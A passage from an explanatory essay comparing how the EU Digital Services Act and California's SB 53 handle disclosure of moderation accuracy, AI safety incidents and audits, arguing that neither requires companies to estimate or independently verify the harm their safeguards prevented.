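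The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how much content they removed and how accurate their automated moderation is, including its possible error rate. The error rates help in calculating a net figure because they give some idea of how often a platform blocks innocent users. The largest platforms must also assess the serious risks their services create, take effective measures against them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, but the platform chooses the auditor.

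Of the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to requiring a counterfactual, because an auditor cannot judge whether a measure is effective without some idea of what would have happened without it. But the Act does not require a platform to publish a figure for the harm its measures prevented. An auditor who only compared risks before and after a measure would also credit it with the effects of every other change in that period, which is the same problem as with the subsidy scheme's fixed baseline.

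California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments for new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those reports may eventually reveal some of the harms that safeguards failed to prevent, which labs' counts of banned accounts leave out. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A developer could therefore break the law by making up a figure for prevented attacks, but probably not by choosing a generous baseline and disclosing it.

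None of the three requires a company to estimate how much harm its safeguards prevented, or to have an outsider check any estimate it publishes. A company can therefore report its blocked events as prevented harms without the kind of review that cut the Medicare contractors' figure from $586 million to $133 million.
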